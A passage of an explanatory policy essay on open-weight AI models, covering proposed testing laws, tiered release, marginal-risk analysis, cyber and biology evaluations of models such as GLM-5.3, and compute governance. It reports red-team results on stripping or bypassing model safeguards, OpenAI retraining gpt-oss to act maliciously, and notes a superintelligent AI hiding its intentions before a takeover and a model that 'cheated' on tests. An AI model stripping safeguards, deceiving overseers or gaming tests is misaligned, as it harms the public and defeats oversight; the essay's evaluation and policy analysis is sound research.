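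The first two mainly address his fear of authoritarian power. The third is the only one directly about release. He wants to test whether open models are more dangerous rather than assume they are. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-designed biological weapons.

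The post does not explain what should happen to a model that fails. Anthropic had covered that in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines that rise for repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. A developer below both financial thresholds would be exempt, even if its model were equally capable. This exemption helps startups, but it is hard to reconcile with testing "all sufficiently capable models", because a virus made with help from a small company's model would be just as dangerous.

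### Would the tests amount to a ban?

In Techdirt, Mike Masnick replied that Amodei opposes a ban but would prohibit the conditions that make good open models possible. He mainly objected to a crackdown on distillation. If tests can catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, he argued, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only blocks cheaper competitors. He was also suspicious of mandatory testing, which can become box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He did not raise the same objection to chip controls, because they do not target a business model.

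Masnick is right that training a dangerous model honestly does not make it safer. However, Amodei's main argument against distillation, though open to dispute, is about security. He argues that distillation helps an authoritarian state catch up, and testing models before release would do nothing about a model that the state kept to itself.

Masnick also weakens his own case by doubting that distillation helped Kimi K3 as much as officials claimed. If good open models owe little to distillation, stopping it would not ruin them. A broad rule could still harm them, however. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft might in practice restrict independently built models.

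Whether testing would shut out capable open models depends more on the standard for passing than on the cost of the test. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 and, under controlled conditions, retrained a copy to behave maliciously. The company released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Transformer notes that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw this decision. Under a relative standard like this, an open model can pass once other models have similar abilities, so the rule delays open models but doesn't permanently exclude them. Officials will also accept more danger each time somebody releases a stronger model.

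Under an absolute standard, a model fails if users can get it to do a specified dangerous task, such as taking a novice through every step of making a virus. A closed model capable of this could still pass if its developer's filters and monitoring reliably prevented such use, but an open model would fail because its users can remove the filters. The test would then block open models above a certain level of ability while letting closed ones continue, without explicitly banning open models. Amodei does not choose between the two standards.

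The absolute standard would not have to stop every capable model. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, and developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as detailed virology, that few customers would miss. Hacking ability is harder to remove because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. An absolute limit on hacking ability could therefore prove Masnick right about the best open coding models, though not about open models in general.

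### Alexander's case for waiting

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whose readers include many people worried about AI, looked for whoever was leading the campaign against open weights and wrote that "nobody's admitted to it". Some Trump officials disliked open models because the best were Chinese, but they had not explicitly asked for a full ban. Most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral. A few had proposed policies that would make open weights impossible, but they treated this as collateral damage.

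Alexander thinks the risks are real and doubts that open weights can last, but he advises people concerned with AI safety not to campaign for a pre-emptive ban. He thinks the public hates paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly after a small one, so advocates should save their political capital for dangers that would give no warning before it was too late.

He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, since such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He expects hacking to give plenty of warning. He thinks criminals will do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and governments will then ban the models unless defenders can cope. He also expects warning from bioterrorism, because most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median bioterrorist attack listed on Wikipedia killed nobody, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it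 makes them a thousand times as deadly.

Alexander himself identifies the main weakness in his argument, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that no small attack may come as a warning before a far deadlier one. Attacks would go from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly in about nine doublings. If each doubling took four months, that would take three years. If serious attempts came at random, on average once every five years, the chance of none in that time would be 55%. He replies that AI will make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. At an average of one attempt a year, the chance of no warning falls to about 5%. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on how often attempts would occur, which nobody knows.

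A ban after the first disaster would also leave existing copies in circulation. Alexander's plan works only if the model used in a small attack is too weak for a catastrophic one, since officials can then stop the release of its successors. If the model was already capable of far worse and the first attacker used it badly, someone else could use a copy to cause the catastrophe.

Alexander's argument is about political strategy, and someone could accept it and still think mandatory tests are justified. He would let advocates support otherwise good policies that happen to damage open weights, as long as they admit the damage. He also has some sympathy for defenders of open weights. He thinks that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights may determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", and he wants these defenders to have a chance to show that they can prevent even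 small disasters.

He had been more hostile to openness in 2016, when OpenAI planned to publish its work. At the time, he expected AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could copy and improve. Because training now takes so much computing power, someone with a copy of a frontier model can use it but cannot easily build a better one.

### Releasing in stages

Some proposals fall between releasing a model in full and withholding it. One is staged release, which OpenAI tried with its GPT-2 language model in 2019. It published a small version in February, then larger ones while it watched for misuse, and the largest in November. Staged release gives people time to prepare, but each step is irreversible, and a small version may reveal little about what a much larger one can do.

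Özcan and colleagues propose different levels of access depending on how safe a developer can show its model to be. Government AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to develop the thresholds and testing methods.

| Result of testing | Access |
|---|---|
| Low risk | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a danger threshold, but useful to science | Identified, qualified researchers can download the weights |
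| Too risky to hand over the weights | Researchers work with the model in a controlled environment |
| Too risky for any form of openness | No outside access to the weights |

The second level is modelled on UK Biobank and other medical databases that give sensitive records only to approved researchers. It resembles Mill's poison register. However, one careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public, as happened with the first Llama model. Requiring recipients to work in a controlled environment avoids this, but a hospital could not then keep the model on its own machines, and researchers would again depend on a company's permission.

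The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and her co-authors worked, later proposed combining tiered release with European public procurement to support European developers of open models. It feared that a single serious incident might discredit openness altogether. Hedlin similarly wants the United States to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. A strong supporter of open source could agree with both the procurement plan and Hedlin's goal, since making a model safer does not restrict what anyone may do with it.

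Mishcon de Reya wants tiered access for professionals too, because closed services often refuse legitimate security work even when the system's owner has authorised it in writing. That would answer part of the complaint from Hugging Face's defenders. But someone would have to verify these users before an emergency, and independent researchers might find it hard to qualify.

### Who wants what

American proposals for mandatory testing have multiplied since July. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). OpenAI supported it in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). At the time, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would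 override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

That month a coalition including the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate for binding standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). In November, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined a bill with civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

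The White House has so far preferred voluntary tests. Its framework for closed models provides for a 30-day review before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell 2026, in *SCOOP*).

| Position | Who has taken it |
|---|---|
| Ban all open weights | Alexander found no organisation openly leading a call for this |
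| Mandatory tests or audits | Anthropic, OpenAI, the September coalition, sponsors of the House proposals |
| Voluntary tests or guidelines | The White House, for closed models; the R Street Institute |
| No new restrictions on open models | Marc Andreessen; Jeffries opposes nearly all |

Supporters of mandatory testing disagree about how much power the government should have. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or to the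 independent evaluators.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the company's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of not issuing one. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

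The draft requires officials to prove their case to a judge before they can stop anyone, which Hashim dislikes but a libertarian might like. But its procedures suit closed models better than open ones. The draft requires evaluators to examine developers and their models periodically, and a court can order a company to switch off a hosted model at any time. An audit or a court order helps much less if it comes after a model's weights have been published.

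## How much danger an open release adds

A regulator or court that wants to stop a dangerous release has to decide how dangerous the model is compared with what people can already get. Researchers can now measure open models' abilities fairly well, especially in hacking. They know much less about how much harm those abilities cause, and much of the dispute over risk is about how to estimate that harm from the abilities.

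### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to judge marginal risk that they adapted from computer security. They ask an analyst to do six things:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
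4. Look for evidence that open models add to that risk despite those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues' cyber example was the automated search for flaws in software. The threat came from lone hackers, small groups and teams working for governments. All of them already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it breaks. Defenders could use the same tools, build several layers of protection, and pay outsiders who reported flaws. At the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because looking for flaws is often legitimate and a company monitoring its customers may not be able to tell a security tester from an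 attacker. At the fifth step, they expected defenders to use language models too.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, provided that defenders kept their better access to the best tools and spent money on using them, and that improvements in the models did not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

The method does not always support release. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk. Users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and people had already used them to hurt others. Such evidence of actual harm is still rare in arguments about hacking and biology.

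Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. One had shown that open models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that such studies did not establish an added risk, though they did not call them wrong. They also acknowledged that their method leaves out the benefits of a release and any danger nobody has thought of yet.

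The estimated danger of an open release can depend on the baseline. A new open model may add a great deal of danger compared with a web search, but compared with a closed model of equal ability, the increase comes mainly from losing the ability to monitor use and withdraw access. If another company was going to publish an equally good model two months later, the release adds two months of exposure. A developer can honestly use this last baseline, but if all its competitors do the same, each can call its own release harmless.

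### What has changed since the NTIA's report

The NTIA applied the marginal-risk idea in July 2024, when it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. This was reasonable at the time because open models were far from able to carry out a cyberattack by themselves, and the strongest ones were American, so the US government could still have restricted them if necessary.

Neither condition holds any longer. In 2026 open models have completed full simulated attacks, and the strongest come from China. Governments also run their own tests. Someone who cites the NTIA's report today as evidence that open weights are safe is relying on an assessment of much weaker models, and the agency expected its answer to need revising.

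### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers often describe an open model's ability by finding the closed model that scores about the same and counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method to assess hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai).

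AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

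AISI then tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may have lost track of a long plan rather than lacked the skill for the next step.

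AISI therefore estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does similar work for the US government, reached a compatible result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The non-profit research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. That is eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), this general gap had widened slightly since October 2025, while the cyber gap measured by AISI had narrowed.

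| Who measured it | What they compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's hacking ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
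| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3's hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these figures probably make open models look more capable than they are, because developers may train on public test questions, deliberately or not. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. On a well-known public test of software repair, the model scored 75%, against 87% for Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, it scored 42% against 61%.

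Other features of the tests, by contrast, make open models look less dangerous than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. More importantly, CAISI tested the closed models' abilities with their developers' outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. A criminal who uses a closed model has to get past those safeguards and may lose the account. An open model can therefore score lower on every benchmark and still be the most useful tool a criminal can get.

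CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. CAISI tested the model with its trained refusals in place and describes the results as a lower bound on misuse, because people who run the model themselves can remove those refusals.

### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

The two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before the company published its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

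They also ran ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

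Within about a month, this reassuring result was no longer a good guide to open models in general. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Baptista and Chen, the company gave the model to selected partners first and promised to publish the weights about two weeks later, after security checks. Only verified users were to have access to its most sensitive cyber functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying a release of weights for safety reasons.

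On 29 September Anthropic published tests of the new model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted in April. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the main figures:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
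| Taking full control of a program's execution, 100 tasks from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

Differences this small could easily be chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on the second test, and Anthropic interprets this as a threshold that the newer models have crossed. An attacker with a 12% success rate can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 73% of the time. The true figure for any one flaw could be much higher or lower, since some flaws are easier to exploit than others.

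Anthropic also had a researcher use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent such uses. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

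Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of a free competitor, but several organisations with less at stake also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI had already described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note. Japan's AI safety institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

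Irregular also found that when it planted flaws in open-source code for GLM-5.3 to find, the model often recalled the original code, which could reveal what had changed. Recall contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Scores on familiar code may therefore overstate how well a model would find flaws in a company's private software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the finding casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison with Mythos Preview. Recall cannot easily explain the browser flaws, because nobody had reported them before.

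Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a less alarming estimate, that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. That would put it behind Mythos Preview, which was only about four months old when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 may be better at building exploits than at other parts of hacking. Even if Epoch's estimate is right, few defenders could replace much of their old software in seven months, let alone four.

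OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that early tests of other open models suggested a smaller threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to run code on any of the 41 flaws. Anthropic's later tests make that result a poor guide to GLM-5.3, though it was fair evidence about Kimi K3.

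A better objection is that all these tests measure only ability. Anthropic's conclusion that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do is a sensible inference from the model's ability and weak safeguards. But it doesn't establish how many people will attack something with the model, or how often they will succeed against a defended target. "The Last Ones" can't be used to estimate either, since it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its designers deliberately included.

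### Do attackers or defenders gain more from hacking ability?

The answer for hacking at the fourth step of the marginal-risk method has changed since 2024. The signatories of the July 2026 letter and their critics disagree about the fifth step, which is to assess how easily people can defend themselves. The signatories expect wide access to help people find and repair weaknesses, while the critics expect it to help attackers more.

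Defenders have some advantages because they can scan their own code before they sell it and watch their own systems for signs of a break-in. Kapoor and colleagues therefore expected automation to favour defenders. Experience with Mythos Preview partly supports this view, since Anthropic's selected partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

But most organisations were not selected for Anthropic's programme. Small software companies and volunteer projects outside it had to wait for something comparable, and GLM-5.3 is cheap enough for many of them to use. Zhipu launched a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that the model could be very useful to companies trying to secure their systems. AISI's cost figures for the previous version, GLM-5.2, are also encouraging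 for defenders with little money. It cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that both models always solved. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself after OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026.

Attackers get the same savings, and a fix protects users only after they install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI examined security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. Anyone can read a fix to open-source software and work out the flaw, but this used to take scarce skill and time. Software makers can respond by delivering updates sooner after they publish a fix.

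An open release will probably benefit some defenders and harm others. A browser maker that finds a flaw can repair it for most of its users within days. A hospital with a ten-year-old scanner may have no update to install, even if it uses a model to find the exact flaw. An open model therefore helps the browser maker much more than the hospital, and many criminals would rather attack the hospital.

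The harm an open release adds depends heavily on how defenders respond. Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the share that succeed and the average damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The monthly damage is $20 million. If a new open model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $45 million. If defenders then use the same model to bring the success rate back down to 2%, the damage is $30 million, which is $10 million more than before the release. They would have to cut the success rate to about 1.3% to bring the damage back to $20 million.

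The figures are imaginary, but they show why neither side can settle the argument with benchmark scores. A score may help predict the success rate against unprepared targets, but it is little help in predicting the number of attempts or how quickly defenders improve. Investigators could help by recording which models criminals used, and testers could put the same model on both sides of a simulated attack.

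A delay is valuable if defenders use it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for those with access to the closed ones. Zhipu seems to have accepted a version of this idea when it gave partners two weeks of early access, though that is very little time to repair software. Its plan to restrict the most sensitive functions to verified users also offered weak protection, since Anthropic easily got past the published model's safeguards.

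Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a few organisations from holding too much power. People who give that reason a lot of weight can accept Anthropic's measurements and still favour release despite the cyber risk.

### Biological weapons

Biology needs separate analysis because the evidence is weaker, the worst outcome is far more severe, and defence is slower. The relevant threat for an open model is a person with little laboratory training who wants to make a known dangerous virus. A government weapons programme already has experts, so it would gain less from a chatbot.

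The risk of biological attack existed before language models. Much of the information needed for an attack is in scientific papers, but attacks are rare and most have failed. Existing defences include controls on dangerous samples, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and public-health agencies that look for outbreaks. These defences act on materials and disease, so they apply whether an attacker got the information from a model or a library.

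The early evidence on what models add was reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues cite two trials from 2024. In one, the research organisation RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and experts found no significant difference between their plans. In the other, OpenAI gave 100 biologists and students internet access, either alone or with GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

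Models have improved much since then. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols, and working out why an experiment had failed. Their skill at diagnosing failed experiments matters because sceptics had argued that novices fail for lack of practical experience, which they can't get from reading papers. The report described models in general rather than open ones. Open models were then four to eight months behind closed ones, so the best of them have probably reached a similar level by now, though this is inferred from their general ability.

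In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire biological weapons scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Such a plan would still have to be carried out in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site tested laboratory work directly in the summer of 2025, when 153 novices attempted harmless tasks similar to those involved in making a virus, some with language models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core sequence of tasks, so the models made no detectable difference to the main result. People with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

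This is better evidence about harm than any quiz score, and it counts against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist. It is less informative about the models of late 2026, and not very informative about people who already have some training, since they may need help with only one or two steps.

In CAISI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model could do badly by confidently giving useless instructions. The result shows that Zhipu's safeguards were looser than its American competitors', which matters less for an open model because users can remove its safeguards.

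The signatories' argument about defence applies better to software than to biology, where defenders gain less from wide access. A browser maker can use GLM-5.3 to find a flaw and fix it the same week, but nobody can protect a population from a new virus that quickly. Open models can help researchers design vaccines and detect outbreaks, though many of these researchers could do the work through controlled access. But biological attacks also have more bottlenecks than hacking. An attacker needs materials, equipment and weeks of careful work, so better screening of DNA orders may reduce the risk more than withholding one model would.

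### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most tests measure what a model does as its developer released it. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a determined attacker could turn the open model into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues describe training one copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and another at hacking, then comparing both with existing models.

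Both altered versions of gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "high" level of danger in both areas. The altered gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models, but did not advance the frontier by much.

OpenAI's test is close to the fourth step of the marginal-risk method, and it is a much better test for an open model than counting refusals. CAISI, by contrast, did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without its trained refusals. However, OpenAI measured only ability, and an attacker with better training methods might later get more out of the same weights. It also compared gpt-oss only with the models of August 2025. The test supports the decision to release gpt-oss, but the developer of a much stronger model would have to repeat it.

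### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If users can undo a model's refusals, its developer can try not to teach it the dangerous material at all. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

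The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. This is the most promising result so far for people who want both open weights and protection against biological misuse, because every copy of the model keeps the protection.

Filtering out dangerous information may work less well for larger models. The models tested were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model may be able to work out some of what its developer removed. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering should therefore hinder a novice who does not know what to look for more than a trained biologist who can find the right papers.

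## Whether the state should control computing power

A government cannot make a foreign developer filter its training data, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has already published. The chips a developer needs are easier to control, so supporters of compute controls want to act earlier, when a company buys or rents the machines to train a model. Many libertarians fear that a government with the power to ration computing would use it against much more than dangerous models, and a few have been trying to write protection against this into state law.

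### Why regulators look to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other things a developer needs. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas a large cluster of chips fills a building and may use as much electricity as a town. Officials can count chips, and sellers can refuse particular buyers. Very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The paper also warns that controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and it advises governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

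Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends chips to certain countries or buyers. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022. Customer checks, like similar rules in banking, require a cloud company to find out who is renting its machines. The Commerce Department proposed such checks on foreign customers in January 2024 but never finished the rule.

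A milder measure is a reporting threshold, which requires developers to tell the government when they train a model using more than a set amount of computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

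Developers can estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying the number of weights the model uses for each token by the number of tokens it trains on, and then by six. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which used 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of Biden's. So neither threshold would have covered the model behind the stock-market shock of January 2025. A threshold low enough to cover it would also have covered many models that nobody is worried about.

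A rule that requires developers to report large training runs does not stop anyone from computing. A libertarian may still object that officials would need a list of these runs before they could license them.

### The right to compute

The campaign for a right to compute goes back to Steve Cobb, who moved to New Hampshire with the Free State Project, an effort to bring enough libertarians to one small state to influence its politics. Cobb set up a website in about early 2024 and wrote a model policy, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. California's SB 1047 particularly worried him. He summarises his principle as "You have the right to do something until you violate somebody else's rights." Mill would have agreed with most of this principle, but it does not settle whether publishing a dangerous model violates anyone's rights.

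Cobb gave the idea to Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative in New Hampshire, who proposed an amendment to the state's constitution. Ammon was reacting to Biden's order, which he thought would help large companies and hurt startups. The idea reached Montana through the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank, and Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who had already passed a law protecting cryptocurrency mining. Tanner Avery of the institute told Pluribus News that rules for AI developers could stifle open-source models as well as startups.

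In April 2025, Montana became the first state to enact a right-to-compute law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires that any restriction on privately owning computing resources, or using them lawfully, be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Its definition of computing resources includes hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning, so it probably covers running a downloaded model at home, and perhaps publishing one.

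American courts normally uphold an economic regulation if the legislature could have had any legitimate reason for it, and a challenger must rule out every such reason. Montana's test shifts the burden to the state. If the state required a licence to own more than 1,000 AI chips, an owner could sue, and the state would have to prove that clusters of that size posed a grave danger and that a milder rule, such as registration, would not be enough. Thierer, who welcomed the bill, says innovators become "innocent until proven guilty".

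This strongly protects against a state acting on a vague fear. It also makes it hard for the state to act on a danger that has not yet caused harm, because the best evidence may come from tests that the developer has no duty to run. The act lists some compelling interests, including preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. The list isn't exhaustive, and a court would surely add preventing mass killing, but the state would still have to show that its rule was necessary.

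The act also has a section on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power station. The operator must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes recognised standards into account, and a plan written under federal rules meets this requirement. But the operator writes the policy after deploying the system, the section sets no penalty, and nobody has to review the result. An earlier title of the bill referred to "shutdown capabilities", which legislators replaced with the risk policy. This weakened the bill considerably, because a written policy does not ensure that anyone can turn the system off.

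More importantly for the dispute over weights, the act binds only Montana's state and local governments, so it has no effect on federal law, including export controls. A later legislature could also repeal it more easily than a constitutional amendment like the one Ammon wanted.

### From a model law to New Hampshire's HB 1124

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted the idea and now promotes its own Right to Compute Act. In January 2026 Ammon introduced an ordinary bill, HB 1124, similar to Montana's act. In *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*, ALEC's Morabito told legislators that the bill "flips the burden of proof" and would force government to justify new burdens before they took effect. He overstates the second point, at least if the bill would work like Montana's act, which creates no advance review.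 Under that act, a restriction applies until somebody persuades a court to block it.

A House committee backed the bill 15–0, and the House passed it on 11 March, according to the docket of the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), an advocacy group's tracker, shows 96 public submissions against the bill and 11 in favour, though people who submit testimony are not a fair sample of the public. A Senate committee then voted 5–0 to send the bill to interim study, and the Senate did so on 14 May. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law. Supporters will have to introduce a new bill, while Montana's act remains in force.

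Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants AI regulation, called the idea "deeply out of touch" with a public that supports rules for AI. That gives politicians a reason to hesitate, but people usually want a constitutional right because they expect a majority to oppose them.

### Nvidia, Anthropic and the Chinese market

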